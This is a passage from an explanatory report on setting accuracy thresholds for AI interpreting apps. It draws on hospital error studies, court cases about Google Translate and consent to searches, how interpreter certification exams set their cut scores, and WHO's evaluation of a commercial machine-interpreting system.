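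Other studies give a mixed picture. *Evidence Summary* cites research in which patients without professional interpreting at admission and discharge stayed longer in hospital and returned more often. *Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events* summarises earlier work in which language had no apparent effect on deaths in hospital and lengthened stays only for some conditions. Fox News' *Language barrier may raise rate of pediatric hospital errors* describes a study of children in hospital that found no overall link between requests for an interpreter and hospital errors. However, Spanish-speaking families who asked for an interpreter were twice as likely to experience an error as those who didn't. Families who ask probably speak less English, so this result is not evidence that the interpreters caused the errors. *The impact of hospital language on the rate of in-hospital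 harm* (Reaume, Batista and colleagues, 2020), a study of home care recipients in Ontario, reported a lack of data on whether care in a patient's own language reduces harm in hospital.

Malpractice claims give more detail about causes but cover only the patients who complain. Gonzales, in *Medical interpreters in short supply as health coverage grows*, describes a 2010 review of 1,373 claims by the public health school at Berkeley and the National Health Law Program. The reviewers traced 35 cases of severe harm, including deaths and brain damage, to inadequate interpreting. *Evidence Summary* reports that these claims cost the insurer more than $5 million over four years. Ramirez's case alone cost roughly fourteen times as much as all 35 combined, so an average cost per claim would depend heavily on whether the sample included a case like his.

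The 35 cases were 2.5% of all the claims, while Clancy puts the share of Americans with limited English at nearly 9%. The lower share of claims probably shouldn't reassure anyone, because a patient who misunderstood an instruction may never find out that there was a mistake, and suing a hospital is difficult in a language you don't speak. The insurer's hospitals may also have treated fewer patients with limited English than the national figure suggests.

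Courts also have trouble separating causes. In *Without proper language interpretation, sight is lost in Oregon*, Carbone, Gorrie and Oliver describe a Mexican labourer who got a piece of metal in his eye. He sought help the next day, but surgery came too late to save his sight. The jury estimated that he was 35% at fault through his own negligence, which reduced his award from $350,000 to $227,500.

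According to *Evidence Summary*, almost all of the 35 claims involved poor communication and failure to provide a competent interpreter. The claims are good evidence that hospitals should provide competent interpreters, but they don't show how much harm those interpreters cause through their own mistakes. A hospital needs to know that before it sets an app's threshold at the level of a professional interpreter.

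### How an error changes a legal case

Interpreting errors in legal settings lead to harm through the same steps. English-speaking jurors judge a witness by the interpreter's words, so if a witness says he pushed someone and the interpreter says "hit", the jury hears a more serious admission. If a judge says that a guilty plea will lead to deportation and the interpreter says that it "might", the defendant could accept a deal he would otherwise have refused. Asylum claims often depend on whether the applicant tells the same story each time. If one interpreter translates a word as "cousin" and the next as "brother", an official may see a contradiction and disbelieve everything else.

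An appeal can in principle correct such mistakes, but it is often impossible to show that one occurred. American court transcripts usually contain only the interpreter's English, so nobody can check the interpretation later unless someone recorded the original speech. Lawyers are also generally expected to object on the spot, but a lawyer who doesn't speak the language won't know when to object. Appeal judges then defer to the trial judge's findings of fact, including findings about what the defendant understood.

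Even a proven language error may not change the result of a court case. In *United States v. Leiva*, an officer used his own imperfect Spanish to ask a driver for permission to search. Defence experts said his question meant something like "May I look for your car?" The driver was standing near the car at the time. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Garcia-Garcia* (2020) recounts that a federal appeals court upheld the search in Leiva because the context made the officer's meaning clear and the driver responded as if he understood. In *United States v. Hernandez*, a court accepted consent to search a home although the consent form used the wrong Spanish word for "search".

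### Searches that turned on Google Translate

American police normally need a warrant or a good reason to suspect a crime before they search a car, unless the driver agrees. Several drivers have argued that they never agreed, because an app mistranslated the question.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas accepted this argument in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018). A state trooper had stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora and questioned him using Google Translate. The trooper believed he had permission to search the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine in it. But the app had translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which it translated back into English as "Can I find the car?" A professional interpreter who reviewed the video counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand.

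The trooper's camera recorded Cruz-Zamora saying "yeah, go", but nobody kept a record of what the trooper typed or what the app displayed, so the court couldn't tell what Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to. The government had to prove consent and couldn't, so the court excluded the drugs from evidence.

The government also argued that the trooper had reasonably trusted the app, because someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a live interpreter either. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make the two equally reliable. The judge thought it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer had better options. In effect, the judge set a different standard for each kind of question, depending on how much harm a mistake would do.

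A Texas court had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *United States v. Salas Antuna*, although the officer used almost the same Spanish phrase. The officer had first asked in English while pointing to his eyes and the boot of the car, and the driver had opened it. This response gave the court some evidence that the driver had understood.

In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, an officer and a driver, Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza, spoke through a translation app. The app worked reasonably well for most of the conversation, though it made some odd errors, such as "My boyfriend is a trailer" when she was trying to say that he drove a truck. When the officer asked to search her car, the app seems to have told her that he liked to search cars. The judge refused to infer from the app's general usefulness that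 it had translated this request correctly, and wrote that it "need only fail once" to undo her consent. The fentanyl the officer found still stayed in evidence, because she had shown him false identification, which together with other suspicious details gave him grounds to search without her consent.

The judge also doubted the app's use of the verb *registrar*, because the government had offered no evidence that it meant "to search". *Registrar* is an ordinary Spanish verb for what police do when they search a car, and a better choice than *buscar*, which mainly means "to look for". The judge had other good reasons to reject the consent, but someone who has to rule on a translation without knowing the language can mistake a correct word for an error as well as miss a real error.

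The same verb seems to have come up in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025). Ceja-Torres showed the court screenshots in which Google Translate turned "search" into the Spanish word for "register", and offered them as examples of mistranslation. If that word was *registrar*, some of the examples may have been correct. The appeal judges upheld the search, finding no evidence of a mistranslation in the actual conversation. Ceja-Torres had read the trooper's questions on a screen, answered in English and nodded when asked about the search. He received a nine-year sentence.

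The evidence in that case included the trooper's testimony that, in his experience, Spanish speakers usually understood the app and were obviously confused when they didn't. But he could remember only the misunderstandings he had noticed, and a driver who misread the question and nodded politely would have seemed to him to understand it.

Under the legal test for consent to a search, a misunderstanding that nobody could have noticed has no effect. In *Garcia-Garcia*, an investigator at a bus station used an app to ask Adan Garcia-Garcia whether he could search his "bolsa", and then found heroin in his suitcase. Garcia-Garcia said he took the word to mean his backpack. The Eighth Circuit considered whether a reasonable officer would have believed that he consented to a search of the suitcase, not what he actually had in mind. The judges admitted that a discrepancy over a second bag "might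 give us pause" if they were deciding the matter afresh, but they were reviewing the lower court's findings only for clear error. One judge dissented.

Courts can disagree about the same conversation. The law firm Goldstein Mehta LLC describes a case in which a panel of the Pennsylvania Superior Court ruled for the prosecution. The full court reheard the case and found the consent invalid, partly because Google Translate had produced nonsensical translations.

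These decisions don't show how often apps mistranslate requests for consent. In the four federal cases described in detail here, the police found drugs, which gave the defendants a reason to challenge the search. A driver carrying nothing illegal who misunderstood the same question would probably have driven away, and no court would have heard about it.

### Weighting errors by the harm they do

An average error rate gives a wrong appointment time the same weight as a wrong dose. To estimate harm, we have to multiply the number of errors of each kind by the chance that they go unnoticed and by the damage they then cause, and add up the results. The estimate of damage should account for whether it can be undone. A court can exclude evidence from an improper search, but an asylum seeker deported because of an error may be killed before a court can correct it.

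The next table compares an interpreter with an app over 1,000 discharge instructions. All the figures are invented. The levels of harm come from the scale that Divi and colleagues used, and the points are a judgement of how bad each level is. Half of the interpreter's errors go uncaught, compared with three-quarters of the app's. For simplicity, every uncaught error causes the harm listed.

| Harm if nobody catches the error | Points per error | Interpreter's errors (uncaught) | Interpreter's harm | App's errors (uncaught) | App's harm |
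|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, temporary | 1 | 60 (30) | 30 | 32 (24) | 24 |
| Moderate, temporary | 5 | 18 (9) | 45 | 12 (9) | 45 |
| Severe, permanent | 100 | 2 (1) | 100 | 4 (3) | 300 |
| Total | | 80 (40) | 175 | 48 (36) | 369 |

The app makes 40% fewer errors but causes about twice as much harm. It would look better if judged by its total errors, or even by its uncaught errors alone. Most of the difference in harm comes from two extra errors per 1,000 instructions, which a test on a few hundred sentences could easily miss.

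The app does worse as long as a permanent injury counts for more than 3 points, so the comparison hardly depends on whether people accept that a permanent injury is 100 times as bad as a minor one. The chance of detection matters less than the mix of errors. If people caught half of the app's errors too, its harm would fall to 246 points, still more than the interpreter's. If the app made only one of the most serious errors rather than four, its harm would fall to 144 points and it would be the safer choice. A hospital could therefore learn more by looking hard for a few dangerous mistakes than by measuring the overall error rate more precisely.

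Replacing the invented figures with real ones would be difficult. Researchers would have to record visits, count the errors, note which ones someone caught, and follow the patients to see who was harmed. Suppose professionals make about one consequential error per visit, roughly as they did in California, and one in 100 of these errors injures someone. A study would need about 1,000 visits to observe ten injuries, and many more visits to tell whether an app caused more injuries than an interpreter did. At that rate, the 89 visits recorded in Massachusetts and California would have led to about one injury in total.

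## How do interpreter certification exams set their pass marks?

Courts set an exam for interpreters and hire people who pass it when they can, because they can't follow thousands of defendants to find out which interpreters do harm before deciding whom to hire. Anyone who wanted a ready-made threshold for AI could borrow the exam's cut score, so it helps to know how cut scores are set and how much error they allow.

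The written stage of the US federal exam for Spanish court interpreters is a two-and-a-half-hour multiple-choice test of reading, grammar, vocabulary and translation, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2024). Candidates need 75% in English and 75% in Spanish to reach the oral stage, so excellent Spanish can't make up for weak English. In the oral stage, which lasts about 45 minutes, candidates sit at a computer and interpret documents and recorded speech adapted from real federal cases.

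| Part of the oral exam | Material | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|
| Sight translation into Spanish | Document such as a police report, 230 words | 10% |
| Sight translation into English | Formal document such as an affidavit, 230 words | 10% |
| Simultaneous, lawyer's speech | 840 words at 120 words a minute | 30% |
| Consecutive, Spanish-speaking witness | About 900 words, up to 50 at a time | 35% |
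| Simultaneous, English-speaking witness | 600 words at up to 160 words a minute | 15% |

The pass mark for the U.S. federal court interpreter oral exam is 80%. Candidates receive one cumulative grade for the whole exam, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination*, so a good performance in one part can make up for a poor one in another.

The federal courts don't seem to publish a pass rate, but the handbook reports that just over 1,360 people were certified between 1980 and early 2024, or about 30 a year. The best official figure for a pass rate comes from New Jersey. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Application to Take the New Jersey Court Interpreter Oral Examination* (2025) gives a rate of 12% for all languages combined and attributes it mainly to candidates overestimating their skills. If that is right, the low rate partly reflects who takes the exam, and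 the exam may be easier than the rate suggests.

### Only selected words count

Test writers choose certain words and phrases in advance, called scoring units, and examiners grade whether the candidate rendered each one correctly rather than grading everything the candidate says. The federal oral exam has 220 units, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2020). The exam contains about 2,800 words, so there is roughly one unit for every 13 words.

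About 45% of the federal units test vocabulary, including legal terms, idioms and slang. Another 27% test grammar and traps such as false cognates, which are words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. The remaining 28% test whether the candidate keeps details that interpreters tend to drop or tone down, such as swearing, street numbers, the word "absolutely", or a word in the middle of a long sentence.

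Examiners work from a guide with examples of acceptable and unacceptable renderings, but candidates don't have to match its wording. New Jersey examiners accept any rendering that is correct in any variety of the language, so a Cuban and a Mexican candidate can use different words for the same thing. The New Jersey Judiciary's *How are the interpreter tests graded?* adds that a unit counts as wrong only if every examiner agrees it is wrong.

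This last rule favours the candidate. Suppose two examiners each misjudge 5% of units at random. A good rendering loses the mark only if both examiners misjudge it, which happens 0.25% of the time, but a bad rendering earns the mark if either examiner accepts it, which happens almost 10% of the time. Someone who got 68% of the units right would score about 71%, enough to pass an exam with a cut score of 70%. The federal exam instead has three examiners mark each part and a lead examiner review their scores, so up to 16 people can contribute to one candidate's result.

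Scoring units make marking more consistent, but examiners don't mark what falls between them, so a candidate who invents a detail in an unscored sentence loses no points. New Jersey also tells candidates that a choppy delivery won't affect their score, though it would annoy a jury. The federal exam had a partial safeguard in 2020, when examiners also judged the performance as a whole and could occasionally pass a candidate who had narrowly missed the pass mark.

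The states' shared exams used to include an overall judgement too. Their organisers dropped it because, according to the Judicial Council of California's *California’s Assessment of the Consortium for Language Access in the Courts’ Exams* (2010), no candidate had ever rendered the units correctly while lacking the necessary language skills. How well a person renders the selected words therefore seems to indicate how well they render the rest, although that may not be true of software.

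### State exams and their levels

Four states founded the Consortium for Language Access in the Courts in 1995 to share the cost of writing exams, and 40 states belonged to it by 2010. The National Center for State Courts has since taken over the exams. They follow the federal model, with 215 scoring units, but don't test simultaneous interpreting of witnesses. The usual pass mark is 70%, and candidates must reach it in each section.

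The Oregon Judicial Department's *Appropriate Passing Scores for Oregon Interpreter Credentials* requires 70% overall for ordinary certification and 80% for the master level. Candidates must also reach the percentage for their level in both the simultaneous and consecutive sections, but the minimum for each half of the sight translation is five points lower. Nevada also uses 70% and 80%, according to the Nevada Supreme Court's *Nevada Annual Court Interpreter Testing Events*.

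New Jersey grades its candidates more finely. Those who score at least 80% in every section become Master interpreters, and those who score at least 70% become Journey interpreters. Candidates who score lower but get at least 55% in every section officially fail, but they are "conditionally approved", which means state-level courts can use them for up to two years when they can't find an approved interpreter. The standard for candidates sent by municipal courts is 55%, so pass marks can differ even between courts in one state.

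The state's records also show that interpreters' skills are uneven. Between 1987 and 2016, Spanish candidates averaged 61% in sight translation and 59% in consecutive interpreting, but only 42% in simultaneous, where just 13% reached 70%. Vietnamese candidates averaged 31% in simultaneous. Scores were this low even though the recording runs at about 120 words a minute, while the New Jersey Judiciary puts average courtroom speech at around 160. Passing at the slower speed is therefore weak evidence that someone can keep up with a real hearing.

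In some languages, no one in New Jersey had reached the top level, Master, by the end of 2016. The highest simultaneous scores were 75% in Turkish, 78% in Arabic and 79% in Vietnamese. A court that required AI to match a Master interpreter in one of those languages would have been setting a standard that none of the state's candidates had met.

### Health care exams and languages without one

The National Board of Certification for Medical Interpreters (NBCMI), one of two American organisations that certify medical interpreters, has oral exams in Spanish, Vietnamese, Korean, Russian, Mandarin and Cantonese. Its *2014 Annual Report* shows that 72% of candidates passed the written exam that year and 41% passed an oral one (419 of 1,033). Oral pass rates ranged from 4% in Vietnamese to 55% in Cantonese. These figures are old, and the gap doesn't show that Vietnamese interpreters were worse at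 the job, because the candidates may have differed in training and the exams in difficulty. But certification may have screened candidates very differently in different languages.

The other organisation is the Certification Commission for Healthcare Interpreters (CCHI). The exam for its CHI credential tests interpreting in Spanish, Arabic or Mandarin. Interpreters of other languages can take the CoreCHI, which tests knowledge of the job in English. CCHI's *ETOE Study Report* (2021), for example, lists an Italian interpreter with a CoreCHI. Her certificate is evidence that she knows how a medical interpreter should behave, but not that she interprets Italian accurately.

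Court exams cover more languages. New Jersey has full exams in 14, including Hmong, Khmer and Haitian Creole, and the Oregon Judicial Department offers certification in nine. Both lists include Amharic, so the hospital in the discharge example could find an exam in its patient's language, but it would test legal material such as affidavits and closing arguments instead of medical instructions about tablets and warning signs.

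These states offer no performance exam in many other languages, including Bengali, Urdu and Ukrainian, which appear on neither list. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Oral Exam Outcomes* (2015), interpreters of these languages take the written exam, attend an orientation seminar, and pass tests of how well they speak each language. They can then work as "registered" interpreters, although nobody has tested their interpreting. Oregon has a similar category. Some languages have only a partial exam. New Jersey tests Turkish interpreters only in simultaneous mode, so they can qualify without showing that they can interpret a witness's answers into English.

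Writing an exam for a rare language is expensive, and checking that it works is even harder. The Consortium preferred to have results from 200 candidates before judging an exam, but accepted 30 or 40 in less common languages. An exam-based rule for AI would therefore be hardest to apply in the languages where hospitals and courts have the most trouble hiring interpreters.

### How experts choose the number

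Exam bodies often set cut scores by the Angoff method. A panel of experts imagines candidates who are only just competent and estimates what proportion of them would get each exam item right. The experts average their estimates for each item, and the average over all the items becomes the cut score.

Suppose an exam has only three scoring units. The experts expect 95% of barely competent candidates to get "jury" right, 70% to retain the word "hours" from the middle of a long sentence, and 55% to know a slang term. The cut score would be the average of the three, about 73%. If the test writers replaced the slang with an easy word like "jury", the cut score would rise, but passing would take no more skill than before. So 80% on one exam isn't necessarily a higher standard than 70% on another.

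The Judicial Council of California gives the fullest published account of how the court exams' pass marks were set. In 2004, a panel of 53 judges, interpreters, programme managers and others used the Angoff method to set the pass mark for the Consortium's written test at 80%. A committee chose the oral exam's 70% pass mark without a formal standard-setting study, after looking at the federal exam's pass mark and at research New Jersey had done when it started its own programme.

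The federal panel instead tried to identify the highest number of errors an interpreter could make before the interpreting affected the fairness of the hearing. This is the closest that any of these exams comes to a threshold based on harm. But the panel relied on expert judgement, and there is no sign that it had data on how many errors real hearings had contained while remaining fair.

California wanted to know whether the Consortium's exams were as demanding as its own, so the study included an Angoff exercise on the Spanish oral exam. Thirteen experts, including federally certified interpreters and university linguists, estimated how a minimally qualified Californian interpreter would do on each unit. Their average cut score was 73.2%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The official 70% is a little over one standard error below that, so it could be slightly lenient or about right. A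 cut score of 80% on the same exam would be well above the experts' average.

The experts disagreed a good deal about where to set the pass mark. If the researchers calculated the standard error in the usual way, the individual pass marks had a standard deviation of about 9 points, so roughly a third of the experts would have chosen one below 64% or above 82%. A panel of three or four people could easily have produced a different pass mark.

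The experts also expected barely competent candidates to do slightly better in the simultaneous section (74.7%) than in sight translation (71.2%), but actual Spanish candidates in New Jersey did far worse in the simultaneous section. Perhaps most of those candidates were well short of competent, and simultaneous interpreting is the skill that untrained people lack most. Or perhaps the experts, who interpret for a living, had forgotten how hard it is. The Angoff method requires experts to imagine someone much less skilled than themselves, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether this panel did so accurately.

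In 1980, two plaintiffs argued in *Seltzer v. Foley* that the federal written exam tested language unrelated to what interpreters encounter in court. The judge upheld the exam, finding that experts had developed it fairly and reasonably. The ruling didn't establish that someone who scores 82% makes fewer harmful errors at work than someone who scores 78%, and none of the published accounts of these exams compares candidates' scores with their later errors in court.

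### Errors and luck at the pass mark

A candidate who scores 80% may have got much less than 20% of the speech wrong, because test writers pick many of the scored units to catch typical mistakes. Suppose the federal exam's 220 units average two words each, making up 440 of its 2,800 words. A candidate who misses a fifth of the units gets 88 words wrong. If the candidate also gets 2% of the other words wrong, that adds about 47, for a total of 135, or about 5% of the exam. If the candidate got 5% of the other words wrong, the total would be about 7%.

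These percentages are guesses, since nobody marks the words between the scored units, and some units are as ordinary as "county". But a passing candidate probably gets well below 20% of the speech wrong. That share still isn't negligible, because missing 44 units in 45 minutes is about one a minute, and many of those units matter in a trial.

Luck also affects who passes. An exam can test only some of the words an interpreter might need, and a candidate may happen to know more or fewer of those words than usual. A candidate's true level here is the percentage of units they would get right over a very large number of similar exams. Passing requires 176 of the 220 units, or 80%. If a candidate with a true level of 78% is equally likely to get each unit right, independently of the others, they would average 171.6 correct units with a standard deviation of about 6, so they could pass with modest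 good luck.

| True level | Chance of passing one exam | Chance of passing at least once in three |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 14% |
| 78% | 27% | 60% |
| 80% | 54% | 90% |
| 82% | 81% | 99% |
| 85% | 98% | Over 99% |

The 78% candidate passes about a quarter of the time, and probably passes within three attempts. The 82% candidate, who deserves to pass, fails about one time in five. The exam is good at distinguishing people at 70% from people at 85%, but poor at distinguishing people within a few points of the pass mark.

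Because most candidates fail, lucky passes could make up a large share of all passes. Suppose 300 people with a true level of 78% and 100 people with a true level of 82% take the exam. About 80 of the weaker group and 81 of the stronger group would pass, so about half of the newly certified interpreters would be slightly below the official standard.

Real scoring units aren't independent. A candidate who loses track of a fast speech can miss several in a row, which makes scores more variable. If this doubled the variance, the 78% candidate would pass about a third of the time. But some units are easy and others hard for nearly everyone, which makes scores less variable than the simple calculation assumes. A quarter is a reasonable rough estimate of this candidate's chance of passing.

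By the same arithmetic, a cut score of 70% in every section is stricter than it looks. A candidate whose true level is 75% throughout the Consortium's exam would pass about 95% of the time if the exam required only 70% overall. Requiring 70% separately in the sight, consecutive and simultaneous sections cuts the chance to around 60%, because bad luck in any one of them is enough to fail. New Jersey softens this by letting candidates retake only the sections they failed. The federal rule allows much more unevenness. Someone who was perfect everywhere else could miss 44 of the 65 units in the lawyer's speech, scoring 32% on it, and still pass, though few people are likely to have such uneven skills.

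To guard against unfair results, New Jersey automatically regrades exams with scores close to a threshold, and in 2020 the federal courts had a second team rescore 10% of the exams near the cut score. Regrading can correct an examiner's mistake, but a candidate's score still depends partly on which words happened to be in the exam.

There is little published evidence on how reliable the oral exams are, meaning how consistently they would score the same person. The federal handbooks describe several statistical checks but don't give the results. The Judicial Council of California calls the available statistics on the Consortium's exams encouraging but asks for more data on the oral ones. Wallace's *Competency-Based Education and Assessment* examines the reliability and validity of the main state exams and identifies several limitations. It proposes combining the exam with training and assessment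 over a longer period, so that the result depends less on performance on a single day.

A set of Texas exams for sign language interpreters has much stronger evidence behind its written test than its interpreting tests. The University of Arizona centre that developed the exams also helped to create the original federal exam. According to *The Texas BEI Interpreter Certification Examinations*, 180 working interpreters tried out the written English test, and its reliability was 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very high. Each interpreting exam was tried out on just three people, whom the developers had already classed as poor, borderline and good, and the scores matched those classes. That is somewhat reassuring, but three people can't show whether the exam separates a borderline pass from a borderline fail.

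### A minimum for starting work

The federal exam's stated purpose is to determine whether someone is "minimally competent for immediate work in the federal courts". Like the state exams, it is criterion-referenced, meaning that candidates pass by reaching a fixed standard, regardless of how others perform. NAJIT notes that this has been the normal approach to interpreter certification since Congress passed the Court Interpreters Act in 1978. The cut score is therefore a minimum, not an estimate of the average certified interpreter's performance. Some certified interpreters barely passed with 80% and others scored far higher, and most interpreters' skills have presumably changed since they took the exam.

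Working conditions differ from exam conditions too. The Consortium's recordings use neutral accents, and its exams don't test whether a candidate can ignore background noise. Candidates finish in under an hour, before fatigue can build up much. But in some ways the exam is harder than the job. Candidates can't ask what a word means, and they know nothing about the case beforehand, whereas an interpreter on the third day of a trial has learned the names and technical terms. It is hard to say whether the exam is easier or harder overall, so a score could overstate or understate a person's accuracy at work.

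Pass marks also reflect how badly courts need interpreters. New Jersey has a 55% category because someone has to interpret when no approved interpreter is free. The federal courts have kept their 80% pass mark and tried to enlarge the pool by offering the exam more often. In 2025 they began holding both stages every year rather than in alternate years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Exam (Information)* (2025). Both responses are sensible, but errors can harm a defendant just as much when the interpreter is only conditionally approved.

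A cut score can't serve as a limit on tolerable harm, because every scoring unit counts the same. A candidate loses one mark for leaving out a "very" or for turning 50 grams into 500. In the Consortium's standard design, 14 of the 215 units are numbers or names, spread over the three sections. A candidate could get all 14 wrong and still pass comfortably by doing well on the rest. This is unlikely, since people who can handle legal terms and slang at speed can usually get numbers right. But a court that cared about drug quantities would still need a separate limit on wrong numbers, such as no more than one in the whole exam. None of these exams appears to have such a limit.

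## If an AI passes a professional exam, what does that show?

Suppose a translation app scores 82% on the US federal oral exam. This shows that it can interpret clear recordings of legal speech well enough to get 82% of the preselected words and phrases right. A court that hires a person with the same score also expects her to follow a witness who mumbles, to speak up when she misses something, and not to add things nobody said, and it is usually right to. The exam tests very little of this, so the court needs some other reason to expect it of the app.

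### What a pass predicts about a person

An exam tests less than an hour of interpreting, and the court infers from it how well the person will do the rest of the job. This inference works because people who have one of the skills tend to have the others. Someone who can interpret a fifty-word answer from memory has probably spent years talking to people in both languages, sometimes in noisy kitchens or on bad phone lines. She also knows what it feels like to miss a word. The organisers of the American states' shared exams relied on this connection between skills when they stopped judging overall performance.

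Certifying bodies, though, require more than a single performance. Rhode Island Judiciary's *National Center for State Courts Certification Exam Announcement* (2026) requires a written exam, an oral exam and a day of training. Australia's certifying body, NAATI, says in *Certified Provisional Interpreter* that its entry-level interpreting test assesses the skills and competencies an interpreter needs to practise. But NAATI examines ethics separately, and its *Ethical Competency Test Candidate Instructions* add questions on the ethical use of AI from June 2026.

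*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) distinguishes competence at a defined task from suitability for a job, and argues that developers must show a test is valid for its intended use. Its example of a well-defined task is detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where the test closely resembles the use. By that reasoning, the app's 82% is decent evidence that it can interpret clear, recorded legal speech. The score is much weaker evidence that the app can replace a court interpreter, and weaker still that it can explain blood thinners to a patient in Amharic.

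### Why the prediction may fail for an app

Software can have one of these skills without the others. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) makes the general point that people take professional exams in a particular context, such as the end of medical school, so those who pass have usually had a certain amount of training. A model can give the same answers without that background.

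Hearing is the simplest example. An app trained mostly on clean audio might interpret exam recordings very well but do badly next to a rattling trolley. The states' shared exams wouldn't reveal this weakness because they don't test listening through noise.

Apps may also fail to detect their own errors. In Braun and Singureanu's mock trials, a lawyer asked, "How did you come to be in possession of the bag?" The machine produced Romanian that meant roughly "Probably will come the in-between-thing, the possession of the bag, me." When the lawyer asked where the witness had been earlier that day, it produced nothing. A human interpreter who had misheard either question would normally ask the lawyer to repeat it. The witness couldn't have answered either question, but an exam that counts scoring units would deduct a few marks for each failure, much as it would if a person chose the wrong word.

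Invented content is even harder for such an exam to catch. Suppose an app inserts a phrase nobody said every five minutes, or nine times in the 45-minute federal exam. On the rough estimate used earlier, scoring units make up about 16% of the words. If an invention loses a mark only when it spoils a scoring unit, the app would usually lose one or two marks out of 220, less than one percentage point. About one time in five, it would lose none. Examiners can accept this gap when they test people, because a competent interpreter has little reason to make things up between the scored words. But with the app, a jury could hear "he had a knife" when the witness never mentioned one.

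Testing ethics has a similar problem. An app could probably answer questions about confidentiality and impartiality very well, but its answers wouldn't show how it behaves when a patient asks it whether the surgery is a good idea. A certified interpreter also has a reason to follow the rules that an app doesn't, because she can lose her credential and her income if she breaks them.

A person who passes in June is also more or less the same person in July, whereas a company can replace the model behind its app overnight and keep the name. The new version may well be better on average, but the exam tested the old one.

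Unlike a human, an app can take the exam repeatedly without getting tired. With 220 independent scoring units, luck alone gives the score of a candidate at the 80% level a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. If an app took 20 different versions of the exam, the standard deviation of its average score would fall to about 0.6 points. Averaging would almost eliminate lucky passes, but it would only measure more precisely how well the app does on exams.

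### WHO's test of machine interpreting

The World Health Organization (WHO) gave a commercial system, made by the company Wordly, something close to an interpreter's exam. WHO departments had been asking whether they could use AI at meetings where they couldn't afford interpreters. According to WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025), the organisation's interpreting team selected 18 speeches from the World Health Assembly of May 2024, three in each of WHO's six official languages. The system interpreted every speech into the other five languages, producing 90 interpretations.

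The team adapted its criteria from those of the United Nations' competitive exam. Markers graded content, and considered expression and delivery only where these affected the meaning. They gave each segment of one or two sentences 1 point for a good interpretation, half a point for a poor one and nothing for an unacceptable one. The pass mark was 75%.

The machine averaged 46%, with scores ranging from 5% to 83%. Only one interpretation, of an Australian speech from English into French, reached the pass mark. The markers also looked for reputational risks, meaning errors that could, for instance, make a speaker look ridiculous or cause a diplomatic incident. WHO treated a single such error as disqualifying, and every interpretation contained at least one, so by that rule the machine failed all 90 times. A lower pass mark would have made little difference to the scores that qualified, since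 only six interpretations reached 70%.

Many of the errors involved names and numbers. Greece became "Chris", and in French and Russian a fall in maternal mortality "by about 70%" became a fall "to about 70%", which would leave more than twice as many deaths. When a speaker ended with Bangladesh's national slogan, "Joy Bangla", the machine treated it as the name of the person chairing the meeting. WHO notes that an interpreter who didn't recognise the words would have repeated them or left them out. Knowing when to do that is one of the skills that examiners can mostly assume human candidates have.

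The published scores also make it possible to compare similar speeches by different speakers. For the four speeches below, the team specified the machine's input language in advance. The averages are calculated from the scores for the five target languages.

| Speech | Original language | Heavy accent | Words per minute | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Russian | No | 122 | 52% |
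| Uzbekistan | Russian | Yes | 123 | 17% |
| Haiti | French | No | 147 | 60% |
| Senegal | French | Yes | 176 | 25% |

The Russian and Uzbek speakers talked at almost the same speed, and both speeches contained figures, names and cultural references. Accent may not explain the whole gap, because the chair interrupted only the Uzbek speaker, and the Senegalese speaker was also fast and nervous. Still, if an exam had used only speakers like the Russian, WHO would have learned very little from it about how well the system would interpret the Uzbek speaker.

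The 46% doesn't measure how the machine compares with a person, because no human interpreted the same speeches under the same marking scheme. WHO chose the speeches for their difficulties and classed half of them as very fast. The average also doesn't show how quality varied, since a machine could score 50% by being poor in every segment or by being perfect in half of them and useless in the rest. Most of the markers were WHO's own language staff, who may have had some interest in the outcome, although bias would have little effect on how they marked mistakes like "Chris".

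These scores are for one product in 2025 or earlier, and WHO intended them as a baseline for later tests. Newer systems may do far better. At the time, WHO concluded that staff could use AI interpreting only in internal meetings, preferably with someone present who understood the languages.

### Scores and real work

AI models have passed many other professional exams. In *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025), models beat the 70% pass mark on certification exams for construction managers. On one of these exams, only 34% of 691 human candidates had passed. The study warns against reading these results as professional competence, and notes that there is no evidence that people who score well above the pass mark do better at the job than people who just reach it. If extra marks don't predict better work even among humans, they aren't a good reason to expect very good work from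 an AI.

Claims about exam results can also turn out to be overstated. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of AI on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, describes how researchers re-examined a model's bar exam results. A more conservative comparison with human candidates put the model at roughly the 40th to 60th percentile, which weakened earlier claims that it matched licensed lawyers.

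Interpreting exams require candidates to interpret speech, which is what interpreters do at work. This avoids a common criticism of professional exams. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. An interpreting exam should predict an app's performance better than a multiple-choice test would, but it is unclear how much better, because the exam leaves out the parts of the job where apps are most likely to differ from people.

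The research group Epoch AI has compared models' scores on its index of many standard AI tests with their performance on tasks that its own staff do. The October round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Although GPT-6 Astra ranked higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that these two models did best on the tasks, each satisfying 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet.

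*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including newer versions of both. None of the six, including the two that topped the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The index alone would have shown a buyer which models led on standard tests, but not that the top two still fell short of the job.

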